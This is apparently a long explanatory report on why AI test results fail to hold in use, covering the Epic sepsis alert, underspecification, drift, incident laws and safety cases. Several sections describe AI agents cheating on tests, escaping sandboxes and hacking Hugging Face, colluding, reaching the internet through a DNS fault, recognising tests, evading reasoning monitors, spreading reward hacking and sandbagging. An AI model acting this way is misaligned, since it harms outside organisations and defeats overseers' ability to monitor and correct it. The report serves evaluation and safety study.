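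The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) concluded from its cybersecurity tests that the details of a model's training substantially affect cheating, and that ability alone doesn't explain it. AISI counted a model as cheating if it went outside the permitted scope or broke an explicit rule. Every model tested attempted to cheat without being prompted to, The Decoder reported. An automated monitor counted the instances and may have missed some, so the true rates could be higher.

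A model's family may predict how it cheats better than how often it cheats. In AISI's tests, OpenAI's GPT-5 models mostly searched the internet and attacked systems outside the test, while Anthropic's Claude models more often got around the restrictions on their test environment. Testers could use this pattern to decide where to look first in the next model from the same family. But the pattern may change if the developer changes its training, and outsiders seldom learn of such changes before release.

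### The agents that left their tests in 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several models could find and exploit weaknesses in software. The test environments were supposed to isolate the models from the internet. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the models escaped these environments, compromised parts of the company's research systems and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Greenblatt (2026) reports in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 agents took part in a single week.

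Hugging Face was the first to notice that an autonomous system of AI agents had broken into its systems, which it announced on 16 July in *Security incident disclosure* (2026). Four days later, OpenAI traced the intrusion to its own tests. Anthropic then disclosed that its models had left a test and reached three outside organisations, according to ABC News' *Anthropic says its AI models escaped test and hacked 3 organizations* (2026). On 5 August, AISI and OpenAI revealed further escapes, as Constantin (2026) reported in *More AI agents escaped their tests, OpenAI and UK reveal*.

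METR had forecast this general kind of failure. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* examined whether the agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using internally could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. METR judged that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments but could not yet make them hard to shut down. It expected that to change substantially within months.

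Some causes of the incident were already familiar. OpenAI found that the agents were trying to cheat on their test, which researchers had seen an AI do in a boat-racing game a decade earlier. The agents also persisted with tasks that seemed impossible. Before the incident, OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and those 198 accounted for 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with one another.

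Nobody appears to have forecast how the agents would organise themselves. OpenAI had given them separate tasks and not allowed them to communicate, but they found ways to share discoveries and divide the work. Some put their own tasks aside to help the group, others refused to take part, and a few tried to stop the transfer of private data. Many agents carried on for days after they had the answer they needed, because they wrongly believed the grader would also check how they had obtained it.

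OpenAI could have seen some of this coming without a forecast. In late May, one of its teams saw agents communicating and reaching the internet without permission, but the leaders who handled a related outage in July did not understand how far this had gone. The Washington Post's *AI models are breaking out of their cages. Their creators are scrambling* (2026) reports that staff failed to notice the collusion for weeks. OpenAI now estimates that its monitoring system, which was not running on these tests, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face's systems.

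The test conditions also mattered. In experiments after the incident, OpenAI found that its models' tendency to attack infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with the instructions and software of the public ChatGPT product. The attack rate in ordinary use would therefore be a poor forecast of the much higher rate in the test, and vice versa. Conditions can also change during a task. Daniel Alabi, an engineer quoted in *When the sandbox won't hold* (Ramesh, 2026), argues that OpenAI should have reassessed the risk each time the agents gained new abilities or tools, rather than relying on an assessment made at the start.

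### Are such failures predictable?

The July incident gives some support to the view that such failures are predictable. The tests combined very capable models, tasks that may have had no solution, reduced safeguards and no monitoring of the models' reasoning. Any experienced tester could have listed cheating and escape as likely failures, and METR came close to doing so. Failures that look random may also follow a pattern that has yet to be found. Zhou and colleagues found such a pattern with their scales, and Schaeffer and colleagues found gradual progress behind many apparent jumps. On this view, most surprises come from poor measurement or from warnings that never reach the right person.

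A sceptic can reply that it is easy to pick out a successful forecast afterwards. METR judged that rogue deployments were "plausibly" possible, which a summer without incidents would not have disproved, and nobody has counted the alarming forecasts that did not come true. METR also did not identify which company the agents would break into, when, or during which test, so OpenAI could have acted on the warning only by tightening security everywhere.

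The strongest argument against forecasting from test results is that a model may not behave in use as it did when tested. In *Measuring alignment eval tells*, Girit, Hariharan and Shor (2026) compared 19 tests of models' conduct with 36 tests of their ability and found that recent models are increasingly able to tell the two kinds apart, often because the setting looks fake or the task looks like a trap. A model that recognises a test of its conduct could behave well only during the test.

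The best evidence for deciding between these views comes from forecasts that researchers scored against results they had held back. These forecasts get the rate of failure nearly right for the same model on similar tasks, but they are much weaker for single cases and weaker still on unfamiliar benchmarks. Developers have forecast the loss of new models well when the training method stayed the same, but no comparable record exists for forecasts of how often a new model will cheat or exceed its permissions. The sceptic is therefore right about single cases and, for now, about the conduct of new models, but the kinds of failure are more predictable than companies' surprise at the July incident suggests.

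Developers and testers could start building the missing record with the next release. Before Gray Swan tests a new model, the model's developer could publish the cheating rate it expects, with a range. Anyone could then compare the forecast's error with that of a simple rule, such as assuming the same rate as for the developer's previous model. If developers' forecasts are more accurate than the simple rule over several releases, an insurer could begin to rely on them.

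## Checking that results hold in use

External validity, the degree to which a test result holds outside the conditions of the test, is often poor for AI systems. Tiedrich (2026), in *A five-step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap*, cites the International AI Safety Report, the work of more than a hundred experts, which concluded that current evaluations often do not predict real-world performance. A hospital that has tested its assistant for summarising patients' letters therefore still has to check whether the results hold on its own wards. An alert for sepsis, a severe and often fatal reaction to infection, shows how far performance in use can differ from test results.

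### The Epic sepsis alert

Epic Systems supplies record-keeping software to more than half of US hospitals and health systems. In 2018 it released a model that calculates a sepsis score for each patient every 15 minutes and alerts staff when the score passes a threshold. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it. Epic's internal documentation gave an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83, according to a report in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of failures involving AI.

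In 2021, Andrew Wong, Karandeep Singh and colleagues at the University of Michigan published an independent check. They took the scores of 27,697 adults over 38,455 stays at the university's hospital between December 2018 and October 2019 and compared them with who developed sepsis. The AUROC was 0.63, where guessing would give 0.5. With the alert set to go off at a score of 6, the results were:

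| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total stays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 843 | 6,128 | 6,971 |
| No alert | 1,709 | 29,775 | 31,484 |
| Total | 2,552 | 35,903 | 38,455 |

The alert missed 67% of sepsis cases, and only 12% of the patients it flagged had sepsis. Staff already knew about many of the cases it did catch. It flagged only 183 patients with sepsis who had not received antibiotics in time, or one in every 38 patients flagged.

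Most of the gap between 0.63 and Epic's figures comes from different definitions of sepsis. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Singh explains that Epic trained the model on cases that hospitals billed as sepsis, although billing practices differ between hospitals and departments. Epic also set the start of sepsis as the time when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The model therefore learned to identify patients whose sepsis clinicians had already noticed. The Michigan team used a definition closer to that of the federal health agencies and excluded scores produced after a clinician had acted. Singh does not think Epic made a mistake in its analysis, but thinks its definition of sepsis was not the one that matters to patients.

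So the original test had poor construct validity, and no hospital could have learned this from the AUROC alone. Malcom's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* also reports that the alert did worse in hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses.

*Accuracy on the wrong line* (2024), a study of image classifiers, found that when many training labels are wrong and the images contain a misleading cue, models that score higher on familiar data can score lower on new data. It also found that stopping the training early prevents this. Billing codes are unreliable labels too, but nobody has shown that this effect occurred in Epic's model.

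### What evaluations of the revised alert found

In 2022, Epic released a new version of its sepsis model that hospitals can retrain on their own patients' data. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, followed 227,091 hospital visits at four US health systems that had retrained it. Its AUROC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, in line with the 0.83 to 0.86 that Epic had reported. The original version's AUROC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84 at the same sites.

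The improvement is real, but the sites differed greatly. To catch 60% of cases, the hospital in Michigan needed a threshold of 14 and the Emory hospitals in Georgia needed 37. A hospital that copied another's threshold could miss most of its cases or send its nurses far too many alerts. Even with the right threshold, staff got between three and seven false alarms for every correct one.

The 60% figure also leaves out some patients. The new version gives no reliable score in the first hour without a blood count, so the researchers followed Epic's advice and excluded patients who developed sepsis before one was available. These patients made up 30% of sepsis cases in Michigan. If they count as missed, the alert caught 60% of the remaining 70%, or 42% of all cases.

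Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, scored the new version against three official definitions of sepsis over 198,494 visits to nine hospitals around Boston. The AUROC was 0.94, 0.89 or 0.85, depending on the definition. The mix of patients mattered even more. About two thirds of the visits were by people who went home from the emergency department, who are easy to give a low score. Among patients admitted from the emergency department, the AUROC of 0.89 fell to 0.75.

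A third study, *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026), changed only the method of counting. The usual method takes the highest score from each hospital stay, using the eight hours before sepsis began or, for patients without sepsis, the whole stay. On 31,951 stays, this gave an AUROC of 0.86. When the team instead checked each hour's score against whether sepsis followed within eight hours, the AUROC dropped to 0.62. It was 0.53, hardly better than chance, when they also simulated muting the alert for some hours after it went off, as many hospitals do, probably because early false alarms silenced the alert just before it was needed.

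These last figures may be unusually low because Tuttle and colleagues tested the version without local retraining. Dutta and colleagues also evaluated each score separately and got 0.84. But nurses receive alerts one at a time, so a hospital should ask for the figure per alert as well as the figure per stay. It should also ask whether patients did better, which none of these studies set out to measure.

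### Equal test scores, different behaviour

A system can also fail in service even when the test measured the right thing. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, trace many such failures to underspecification. A training method is underspecified if it can produce many different models that do equally well on held-out data, which the developer sets aside for testing and which comes from the same source as the training data. The developer can't distinguish between these models using the test, so which one they get depends on chance.

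With underspecification, two models trained in exactly the same way can have different faults. Misleading data, a better-known problem, instead tends to produce the same fault in any model that does well on it. For example, doctors often mark suspicious moles with surgical ink before photographing them, so a model trained on those photographs can learn to detect ink instead of cancer.

D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 image classifiers on the same data with the same program, changing only the random seed, a number that sets a model's starting values and the order in which it sees the examples. On ordinary photographs, the models averaged 75.9% accuracy, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions, they averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. A model's accuracy on the ordinary photographs barely predicted its accuracy on the pixelated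 ones.

Ten copies of a model that detects diabetic eye disease showed the same pattern. The copies gave similar results on photographs from the four types of camera in the training data. On a fifth type, their accuracy varied more, and two copies with nearly identical risk estimates for the familiar cameras gave clearly different estimates. A clinic that bought a new type of camera could therefore have a more or less accurate copy, and the standard test would not have shown which.

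Later work has found the effect in language models. *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds* (2025) reports that, on two standard collections of language tasks, the seed noticeably changes both the overall scores of models adapted to a task and their answers to single questions. The clearest case comes from speech recognition, where Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy (2026), in *Fairness Beyond a Single Run*, adapted a speech model six times, changing only the seed. On held-out recordings, the six word error rates differed by at most 0.04 percentage points. On recordings from another collection, they differed by up to 8.57 points, and the model that did best on the held-out recordings did worst. More than doubling the training data and making it more varied reduced the effect but did not remove it.

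If the supplier of the hospital's assistant retrains the model and reports the same benchmark score, the new version may still handle badly scanned letters differently. A stress test for each condition that matters, such as poor scans, rare abbreviations or a new department, can detect such changes if it is repeated on every version. The supplier can also train several copies, if it can afford to, and report how much they differ.

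Some differences between hospitals don't appear in the text. Two hospitals' letters may look alike even though one hospital records allergies in a separate system that the assistant has no access to. *Omitted Variable Bias in Language Models Under Distribution Shift* (2026) shows that such hidden variables can make estimates of a model's performance in a new setting too optimistic, even when they are corrected for every difference visible in the text.

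### Models that recognise a test

Unlike a sepsis score, a recent language model may recognise a test and behave better than it would in use. *‘I think you’re testing me’* (Nolan, 2025) reported that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 often recognised when researchers were testing it. The news site Forkast writes that Apollo Research, which evaluates models for deception, found signs of such awareness in 41.1% of samples from OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra when the model reasoned at length. OpenAI's November 2026 system card, a technical report on the next version, GPT-6.2 Astra, describes more signs that the model knew it was being evaluated. In some tests, the new version was also better at evading monitors that read its reasoning.

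A simple calculation shows how much this could matter. Suppose that a model breaks a rule in 1% of the tests it takes for real work and never in those it recognises:

| Share of tests the model recognises | Measured failure rate | Failure rate in use |
|---|---|---|
| 41% | 0.59% | 1% |
| 90% | 0.1% | 1% |
| 99% | 0.01% | 1% |

At a recognition rate of 41%, the error is smaller than many others in testing, but at 99% the test understates the risk a hundredfold. Testers cannot simply correct for this, because they usually measure recognition by what the model writes in its reasoning, and a model may recognise a test without writing that it has. Recognition also may not change the model's behaviour. Comparing how the model behaves in tests it recognises and tests it doesn't gives some indication of the effect, but the tests it recognises may be the more extreme ones, in which it would have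 behaved differently anyway.

In its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI cautions that observing no failures does not establish reliability across settings. Testers can make a test harder to recognize by using real inputs from the place where people will use the system. A real patient's letters, for example, contain no invented names or obvious traps.

### Agents that copy one another

Companies increasingly have agents work in teams and build on one another's results, but most evaluations test one agent at a time. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave agents programming problems that each included one wrong test, which every correct program failed. Vaid told the agents not to write code just to pass the tests, and to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. Seven percent of the agents working alone cheated.

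Vaid then put agents into teams with a shared file that listed the code each teammate had submitted in the previous round and whether an automatic check had accepted it. Of the agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

The rise from 7% to 94% overstates the teammate's influence, because team members also read a sentence saying that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. When single agents read that sentence, 30 of 68 cheated. In a later experiment that kept the other conditions the same, one accepted cheat raised the cheating rate from 44% to 96%. Most of the experiments used one OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Luna. Cheating rose from 9% to 86% in a second OpenAI model and from 17% to 58% in a third, while Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases.

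Cheats influenced other agents even after they were caught. An AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, yet 34% of the agents that then saw one also cheated. Warnings from honest agents worked well until the system accepted a cheat, and much less well afterwards. The spread of cheating also depended on the task. In networks of 256 agents, cheating spread between neighbours on one problem, but all 3,055 agents followed the rule on a second problem.

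All the tasks were programming problems with a planted fault, and nobody knows how often a first cheat arises in ordinary work. Still, the results are a good reason to test agents in the setup they will work in, with the same shared files and messages about what counts as acceptable. Vaid advises accepting work only after it passes hidden tests. A hospital whose agents draft, check and file summaries could also keep rejected drafts out of the agents' shared folder, although Vaid has not yet tested whether removing a cheat stops it from spreading.

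### A trial that affects nobody

After the tests, the hospital can run the system on real cases without letting it influence any decision. Dutta and colleagues did this with the revised sepsis alert. For over five months the model scored every adult patient, and the software stored the scores where no clinician could see them. The researchers fixed the model version beforehand and checked a random sample of 35 records to confirm that their program identified sepsis correctly.

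Keeping the output secret protects patients and also prevents it from influencing the data used to test the system. At the four health systems that Wong, Currey and colleagues studied, the alert was already in use. An alert may prompt a doctor to order blood cultures and antibiotics, and those orders are part of the definition of sepsis, so the alert can help create the cases that appear to confirm it. The researchers found no rise in recorded sepsis, which makes a large effect of this kind unlikely.

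For the hospital's summarising assistant, a silent trial could run as follows:

1. Doctors write their summaries as usual, and the assistant drafts one for each patient that nobody on the ward sees.
2. Other doctors take a random sample of patients and compare both summaries with the letters, without knowing which is which.
3. They count serious errors in each, using the definitions from the earlier tests.
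4. The hospital compares the assistant's error rate with its test result and with the doctors' own rate.

The comparison in step 4 is often more informative than the test result. A serious error rate of 4% in drafts is alarming if doctors make serious errors in 1% of summaries, but not if they make them in 8%.

A silent trial cannot show what people will do with the output. Doctors may sign drafts without reading them, and nurses may mute an alert. Silent trials also work badly for agents, because each step depends on the results of the one before, and an agent that isn't allowed to send a letter never receives the reply. To test agents, the hospital needs a realistic copy of its systems. AISI points to guidance from Singapore's AI safety institute on building one and on judging both the result and how the agent reached it.

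### Releasing in stages

When people start to rely on the system, the hospital should begin with few patients and many checks. It should write down in advance what would make it stop using the system, because stopping will be harder once staff are used to the assistant and managers have announced the savings. A maker with a pre-approved plan for changes to a medical device has to do something similar.

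Suppose that the assistant starts on one ward, where a doctor compares each of the first 100 drafts with the letters. The hospital expects serious errors in about 4% and decides to stop at the tenth. The chance of stopping depends on the true error rate:

| True rate of serious errors | Chance of stopping within 100 drafts |
|---|---|
| 4% | 0.7% |
| 10% | 55% |
| 15% | 94% |

The rule rarely stops a system that works as expected and nearly always stops a very bad one, but it misses almost half of systems with a 10% error rate. A first stage can therefore rule out only very bad systems. The next stage, with perhaps 1,000 drafts on several wards, can detect smaller problems. Because the number of errors can only go up, the hospital can apply the rule after every draft without raising the risk of a false alarm. Recalculating the percentage every day and stopping whenever it looked high would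 raise that risk.

The hospital needs a second rule for single events, such as stopping at once if an error seriously harms a patient. It also has to name someone who can switch the assistant off without asking the supplier, and make sure doctors still have time to write summaries themselves.

### Watching for drift

A system that worked when it was released can get worse because its surroundings change, which engineers call drift. Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, examined Epic's original alert as COVID-19 arrived. Within three weeks of a hospital's first case, the average share of patients who set off an alert each day rose from 9% to 21%. Hospitals had a third fewer patients than before but 43% more alerts. The University of Michigan switched the alerts off in April 2020 after nurses complained.

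Hospitals had cancelled routine operations, so the remaining patients were sicker and many of the extra alerts may have been correct. The number of alerts therefore did not show whether the model had become less accurate. Such counts still take little work to collect and are available the same day, and the hospital can use them to decide when to look more closely. For the assistant, useful measures include the lengths of the letters and drafts and how much doctors change before signing.

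To find out whether accuracy has changed, someone has to check results. Dutta and colleagues recalculated the sepsis alert's accuracy every week and found no drift. A hospital could have doctors check a random 200 drafts a week, which takes about 17 hours at five minutes each. If the normal rate of serious errors is 4%, it should expect eight. A common rule is to sound the alarm at three standard deviations above the average:

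8 + 3 × √(200 × 0.04 × 0.96) ≈ 16.3, so at 17 errors

If the error rate stayed at 4%, the alarm would go off by chance about once in six years. If the rate doubled to 8%, the alarm would have a 43% chance of going off each week, and the hospital would notice after a little over two weeks on average. With 50 drafts a week, it would take much longer to notice.

Some methods are meant to save this labour by estimating accuracy from the model's outputs alone. *ODP-Bench* (2025), a comparison of such methods on images, found that they fail when the data contain groups in which a misleading cue is strongly linked to the answer. Surgical ink on photographs of moles is a cue of this type, so the methods would be unreliable for a hospital that needs to check a model on such photographs.

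### How long a failure can go unnoticed

Rare failures seldom turn up in a weekly sample, so the hospital depends on people to report them. Let *r* be the share of drafts with a given failure and *s* the share of those failures that somebody reports. A draft then leads to a report with probability *r* × *s*, and the first report comes after 1 ÷ (*r* × *s*) drafts on average. By the rule of three, the hospital needs about 3 ÷ (*r* × *s*) drafts for a 95% chance of at least one report.

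Suppose that one draft in 10,000 leaves out a drug allergy that could kill the patient, and that family doctors report 5% of such omissions. At 500 drafts a day, the first report will come after an average of 400 days, or 200,000 drafts. For a 95% chance of at least one report, the hospital needs 600,000 drafts, which will take more than three years.

| Share of failures reported | Drafts needed for a 95% chance of one report | Time at 500 drafts a day | Failures by then |
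|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60,000 | 4 months | 6 |
| 5% | 600,000 | 3.3 years | 60 |
| 1% | 3 million | 16 years | 300 |

The last column does not depend on how rare the failure is. If people report 5% of failures, about 20 happen for each report, whether that takes a week or a decade. A hospital that receives one report of a missing allergy should therefore assume the same failure has happened before and search old drafts for other cases.

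Users probably report only a small share of medical assistants' errors, since omissions are easy to miss and clinicians in Unell and colleagues' study rated only 1.6% of the AI's answers. Checking drafts at random can make up for some of this. If doctors catch every missing allergy in the drafts they check, checking 5% of drafts takes about two hours a day and finds as many missing allergies as users would by reporting 5% of them.

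Pooling reports helps far more, because 100 hospitals using the same assistant at the same rate produce 600,000 drafts in 12 days. This is the main argument for reporting incidents to the supplier or a central body. Public collections such as the AI Incident Database and the OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor pool some reports, but they suit events that somebody recognises as a failure of AI. When the sepsis alert did not fire, doctors saw a patient whose sepsis was hard to spot, and only a study of 38,455 hospital stays revealed that the alert missed two thirds of cases.

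### Reporting deadlines in California, New York and the EU

Some laws now require AI companies to tell the authorities about serious incidents:

| Law | Who must report | Normal deadline | Shorter deadlines | Start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Developers of frontier models | 15 days | 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | Large frontier developers, with annual revenue above $500 million | 72 hours | None comparable | January 2027 |
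| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Providers | 15 days | 10 days for a death; 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure | With the other high-risk duties, from December 2027 |
| EU AI Act, most capable general-purpose models | Developers | "Without undue delay" | A voluntary code sets 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | August 2025 |

New York's deadline is the strictest for most incidents, so a company operating in all three places will probably prepare its first report within 72 hours. A short deadline gets a warning out sooner, but the company often won't know the cause by then. The EU's rules therefore allow an incomplete first report, followed by a fuller one.

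The laws also differ in what they count as an incident. California's mainly covers catastrophes, such as a loss of control over a model that injures someone, or harm on the scale of 50 deaths or a billion dollars in damage. A summary that omits an allergy and leads to one patient's death would not normally qualify. The EU's rules for high-risk systems cover a single death or serious injury, although AI in medical devices mostly falls under separate rules for reporting device incidents.

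In California and for high-risk systems in the EU, the 15-day reporting deadline starts only when someone discovers the incident or becomes aware of it. The missing allergy could go undiscovered for three years, and cutting the deadline to three days would bring the warning forward by at most 12 days. Requiring checks on a random sample of results, or an easy way for family doctors to report errors, would save much more time.

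## Judging the evidence: safety cases and independent audits

The hospital has now tested its summarising assistant, run a silent trial and planned its monitoring, and its medical director has to decide whether this is enough. That depends on what each result proves and what it leaves open, which a safety case sets out as a structured argument. The British nuclear industry has used safety cases since 1965 (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026, *Clear, Compelling Arguments*). UL 4600 requires one for driverless vehicles. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) proposed that developers of the most capable AI models write them too.

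### A safety case for the hospital assistant

The hospital's top claim might be that, until 30 June 2027, at most 2% of signed summaries will contain an error that could change treatment. The claim applies only while the July version of the assistant drafts summaries from English letters about adult inpatients and a doctor checks every draft. The hospital chose 2% because its doctors made such errors in about 3% of the summaries they wrote themselves during the silent trial. Three sub-claims support the top claim (all the figures are invented):

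| Sub-claim | Evidence | Stated doubt | The hospital withdraws the case if |
|---|---|---|---|
| At most 5% of drafts contain a serious error | Doctors found 36 in a random 1,000 drafts (3.6%, with a range of 2.4% to 4.8%) | The drafts date from the summer, and winter patients may be sicker | A weekly check of 200 drafts finds 17 or more |
| Doctors correct at least 60% of these errors before signing | They corrected 140 of 200 errors planted in a trial (70%, with a range of 64% to 76%) | They knew they were in a trial | A repeat trial finds less than 60%, or managers cut the time for checking |
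| The assistant runs only within its operating conditions | Software blocks other wards and languages, and the logs show no exceptions | The supplier might change the model without notice | The logs show another version or another group of patients |

If at most 5% of drafts contain a serious error and doctors miss at most 40% of those errors, then at most 2% (0.05 × 0.40) of signed summaries contain one. The third sub-claim is that the assistant is used only in the conditions where the hospital measured both figures.

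The director also has to accept the stated doubts or pay for more work to reduce them, and should personally sign the decision. If a withdrawal condition occurs, doctors go back to writing summaries themselves until someone fixes the safety case.

Feakins and colleagues would also include evidence from before the tests. They point out that an aircraft is safe to fly because of engineers' decisions throughout its development, and that a lack of crashes during testing would not be enough. In their view, many safety cases for advanced AI start too late and argue only that the developer found nothing wrong with the finished model. The hospital's safety case should therefore also record design decisions, such as adding a separate program that copies allergies word for word.

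### How a reviewer attacks each link

A reviewer can start with the wording of the top claim. "Could change treatment" needs a definition that two doctors would apply in the same way. If the assistant's errors do more harm than the doctors' errors, the doctors' error rate is not enough to justify the 2% limit. The reviewer should also check that the 3.6% comes from tests of the whole system, including the search function.

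The step from the sub-claims to the top claim is easier to overlook. Multiplying the two rates is valid only if doctors catch real errors as often as planted ones. Suppose 160 of the planted errors were inventions, of which doctors caught 80%, and 40 were omissions, of which they caught 30%. That gives the 140 corrections in the table. But if four fifths of the assistant's real errors are omissions, doctors will catch only 40% of the real errors (0.8 × 30% + 0.2 × 80%). Even at the measured error rate of 3.6%, about 2.2% of signed summaries would then contain a serious error. That is above the limit, even though both measurements were correct.

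Reviewers can test a piece of evidence by asking how likely it would be if the claim were false. Suppose the hospital also points out that the assistant passed its first stage of release, with fewer than ten serious errors in 100 drafts. An assistant with an error rate of 4% would pass 99% of the time, and one with a rate of 10% would pass 45% of the time. Passing is only about twice as likely at the lower rate, so it is weak evidence that the rate is 4% rather than 10%. It is better evidence against a rate of 15%, at which an assistant would pass only 6% of the time.

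Finally, the reviewer can write a counter-case, the best available argument that the top claim is false. Here it would rest on the omissions. The hospital could answer it by repeating the trial with errors taken from real drafts in their real proportions. If doctors still corrected at least 60%, the safety case would be stronger. Otherwise, the director would have learned this before any patient was harmed.

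### An outside review of a Google DeepMind safety case

Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) attacked a real safety case in this way in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*. Google DeepMind had argued that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by secretly pursuing goals of its own. It reasoned that the model would need both to conceal things as well as the best humans can and to have a basic awareness of its own situation, so lacking either ability would rule out such harm. Tests suggested that the model lacked both.

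The reviewers could not tell what "severe harm" meant, so they chose their own definition, which included losses above $1 billion from a single incident. They also could not tell who would use the model, because the case covered "internal deployment", which might mean one research team or all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees.

The reviewers then looked for ways to cause severe harm without exceptional concealment. In July 2024, one faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost the UK alone an estimated $2 billion or more. Nobody had hidden anything, and the ordinary controls failed. A model with bad intentions might likewise need approval for only one harmful change. The reviewers' other example, a software error that cost the trading firm Knight Capital more than $460 million in 45 minutes, falls short of their own threshold, but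 the CrowdStrike failure is enough to undermine DeepMind's premise.

They judged that the tests moderately supported the claim that the model did badly on DeepMind's tasks, but only weakly supported the claim that it lacked the dangerous abilities in real use. One reason for the weak support was that DeepMind had not ruled out sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does worse than it can.

Barrett and colleagues judged the safety case by the standard for a deployment decision, although they did not know whether Google had used it for one. If it was only a research exercise, some of the gaps matter less. The review took six people about one day a week for three months and produced only one round of criticism. A hospital could hardly do this for every product. However, a supplier could commission one review of the part of the case about the model, and each hospital could then add and check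 the part about its own doctors and patients.

### Whether safety cases invite confirmation bias

The main objection to safety cases is that people who set out to argue that a system is safe tend to notice the evidence that it is. The best-known evidence for this objection comes from a Royal Air Force Nimrod that caught fire over Afghanistan in September 2006, killing all 14 people on board. The aircraft had a recent safety case. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, found that the people who prepared the safety case had assumed the Nimrod was safe anyway because it had flown for more than 30 years. The manufacturer had left about 40% of the hazards open and 30% unclassified, and the independent adviser endorsed the work without reading the reports.

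Long documents make such failures more likely. *LLMs as Judges* (2025) explains that a case may run to hundreds of pages, and reviewers who struggle to find the argument may end up checking mainly the presentation. Feakins and colleagues use the term "paper safety" for cases that merely confirm what a company has already decided. They also report an objection from Ryan Greenblatt, one of the outside investigators of OpenAI's July incident. Greenblatt thinks writing safety cases harms developers' reasoning, and would rather they concentrated on collecting evidence.

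Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper safety case does collect evidence, from the first hazard analysis until the system is retired. Bloomfield and Rushby (2020), in *Assurance 2.0*, accept that bias is a natural concern. Outside reviewers are a good defence, but they usually arrive late. Bloomfield and Rushby therefore want the people writing a case to search systematically for "defeaters", specific reasons why a step in the argument might be wrong, and to record each one in the case with their answer. One open question in the interview study *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024) was whether to leave a defeater in the case after someone has answered it. Keeping it seems better, because the answer may be wrong for the next version of the model.

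There is less evidence that these remedies work than that the problem exists. Barrett and colleagues found serious gaps with a method that one of them had helped to invent, but nobody knows whether their findings would have changed Google's decision. Trying to show that a system is unsafe, as they did, can also bias a reviewer in the other direction. That is the safer error for a reviewer to make, as long as someone else makes the decision. For the hospital's director, the conditions in the last column of the table are probably the most useful protection. If the hospital sets them before the results come in, its staff cannot easily explain away a bad month.

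### How OpenAI uses safety cases

OpenAI began to adopt safety cases after its agents broke into Hugging Face in July. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which the company published on 28 September 2026, states that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any reinforcement learning run on a frontier model. OpenAI called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and doubted that they could soon be as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of ability brings new complexity.

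On 18 November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described how the company now handles a model from training to release. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report, lists three stages: research, use by OpenAI's own staff and public release. Both the model and its safeguards must pass a safety review before the model moves to the next stage. If the evidence falls short, OpenAI may stop training or withhold the model.

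OpenAI's safety argument changes from stage to stage. During research, the company relies mainly on isolation and monitoring, because it does not yet trust a model's training to prevent harm. Once staff use the model for ordinary work, the model can reach the internet and the company's messages and source code. OpenAI can then no longer rely on isolation to argue that the model is safe, so it needs evidence about how the model behaves and whether its filters and monitors work.

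An incident on 20 September shows that one claim in such an argument can fail while another holds. An agent in training found a fault in the service that translates internet names into addresses and used it to send questions to an outside chatbot, so the claim that the agent had no route to the internet was false. The claim that monitoring would detect an escape held, since the system detected the behaviour within 15 minutes. A person began to check it three minutes later, but staff took two and a half hours to stop the job. OpenAI paused training of its most capable models until 1 October and blocked the route in two independent layers. A central control system can now stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order, and the output also stops if the control system fails.

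These are specific claims that an outsider could test, but they are judged by an internal advisory group, which may examine the decision at each stage, and by a committee of the board of the OpenAI Foundation, which controls the company.

### Who checks the evidence

Four types of assessor could review a case like OpenAI's or the hospital supplier's:

| Assessor | Access | Independence | Competence |
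|---|---|---|---|
| The developer | Complete | None | Knows the system best but may share its designers' blind spots |
| A tester chosen by the developer | Whatever the contract allows | Limited, because the developer can choose someone else next time | Often high, but the developer is the judge of it |
| An accredited auditor | Whatever the law or the accreditation scheme secures | Depends on who selects and pays the auditor | An outside body has checked it |
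| A government evaluator | Voluntary, unless a law compels the developer | Free of commercial interest but open to political pressure | Depends on its staff; may include secret knowledge of threats |

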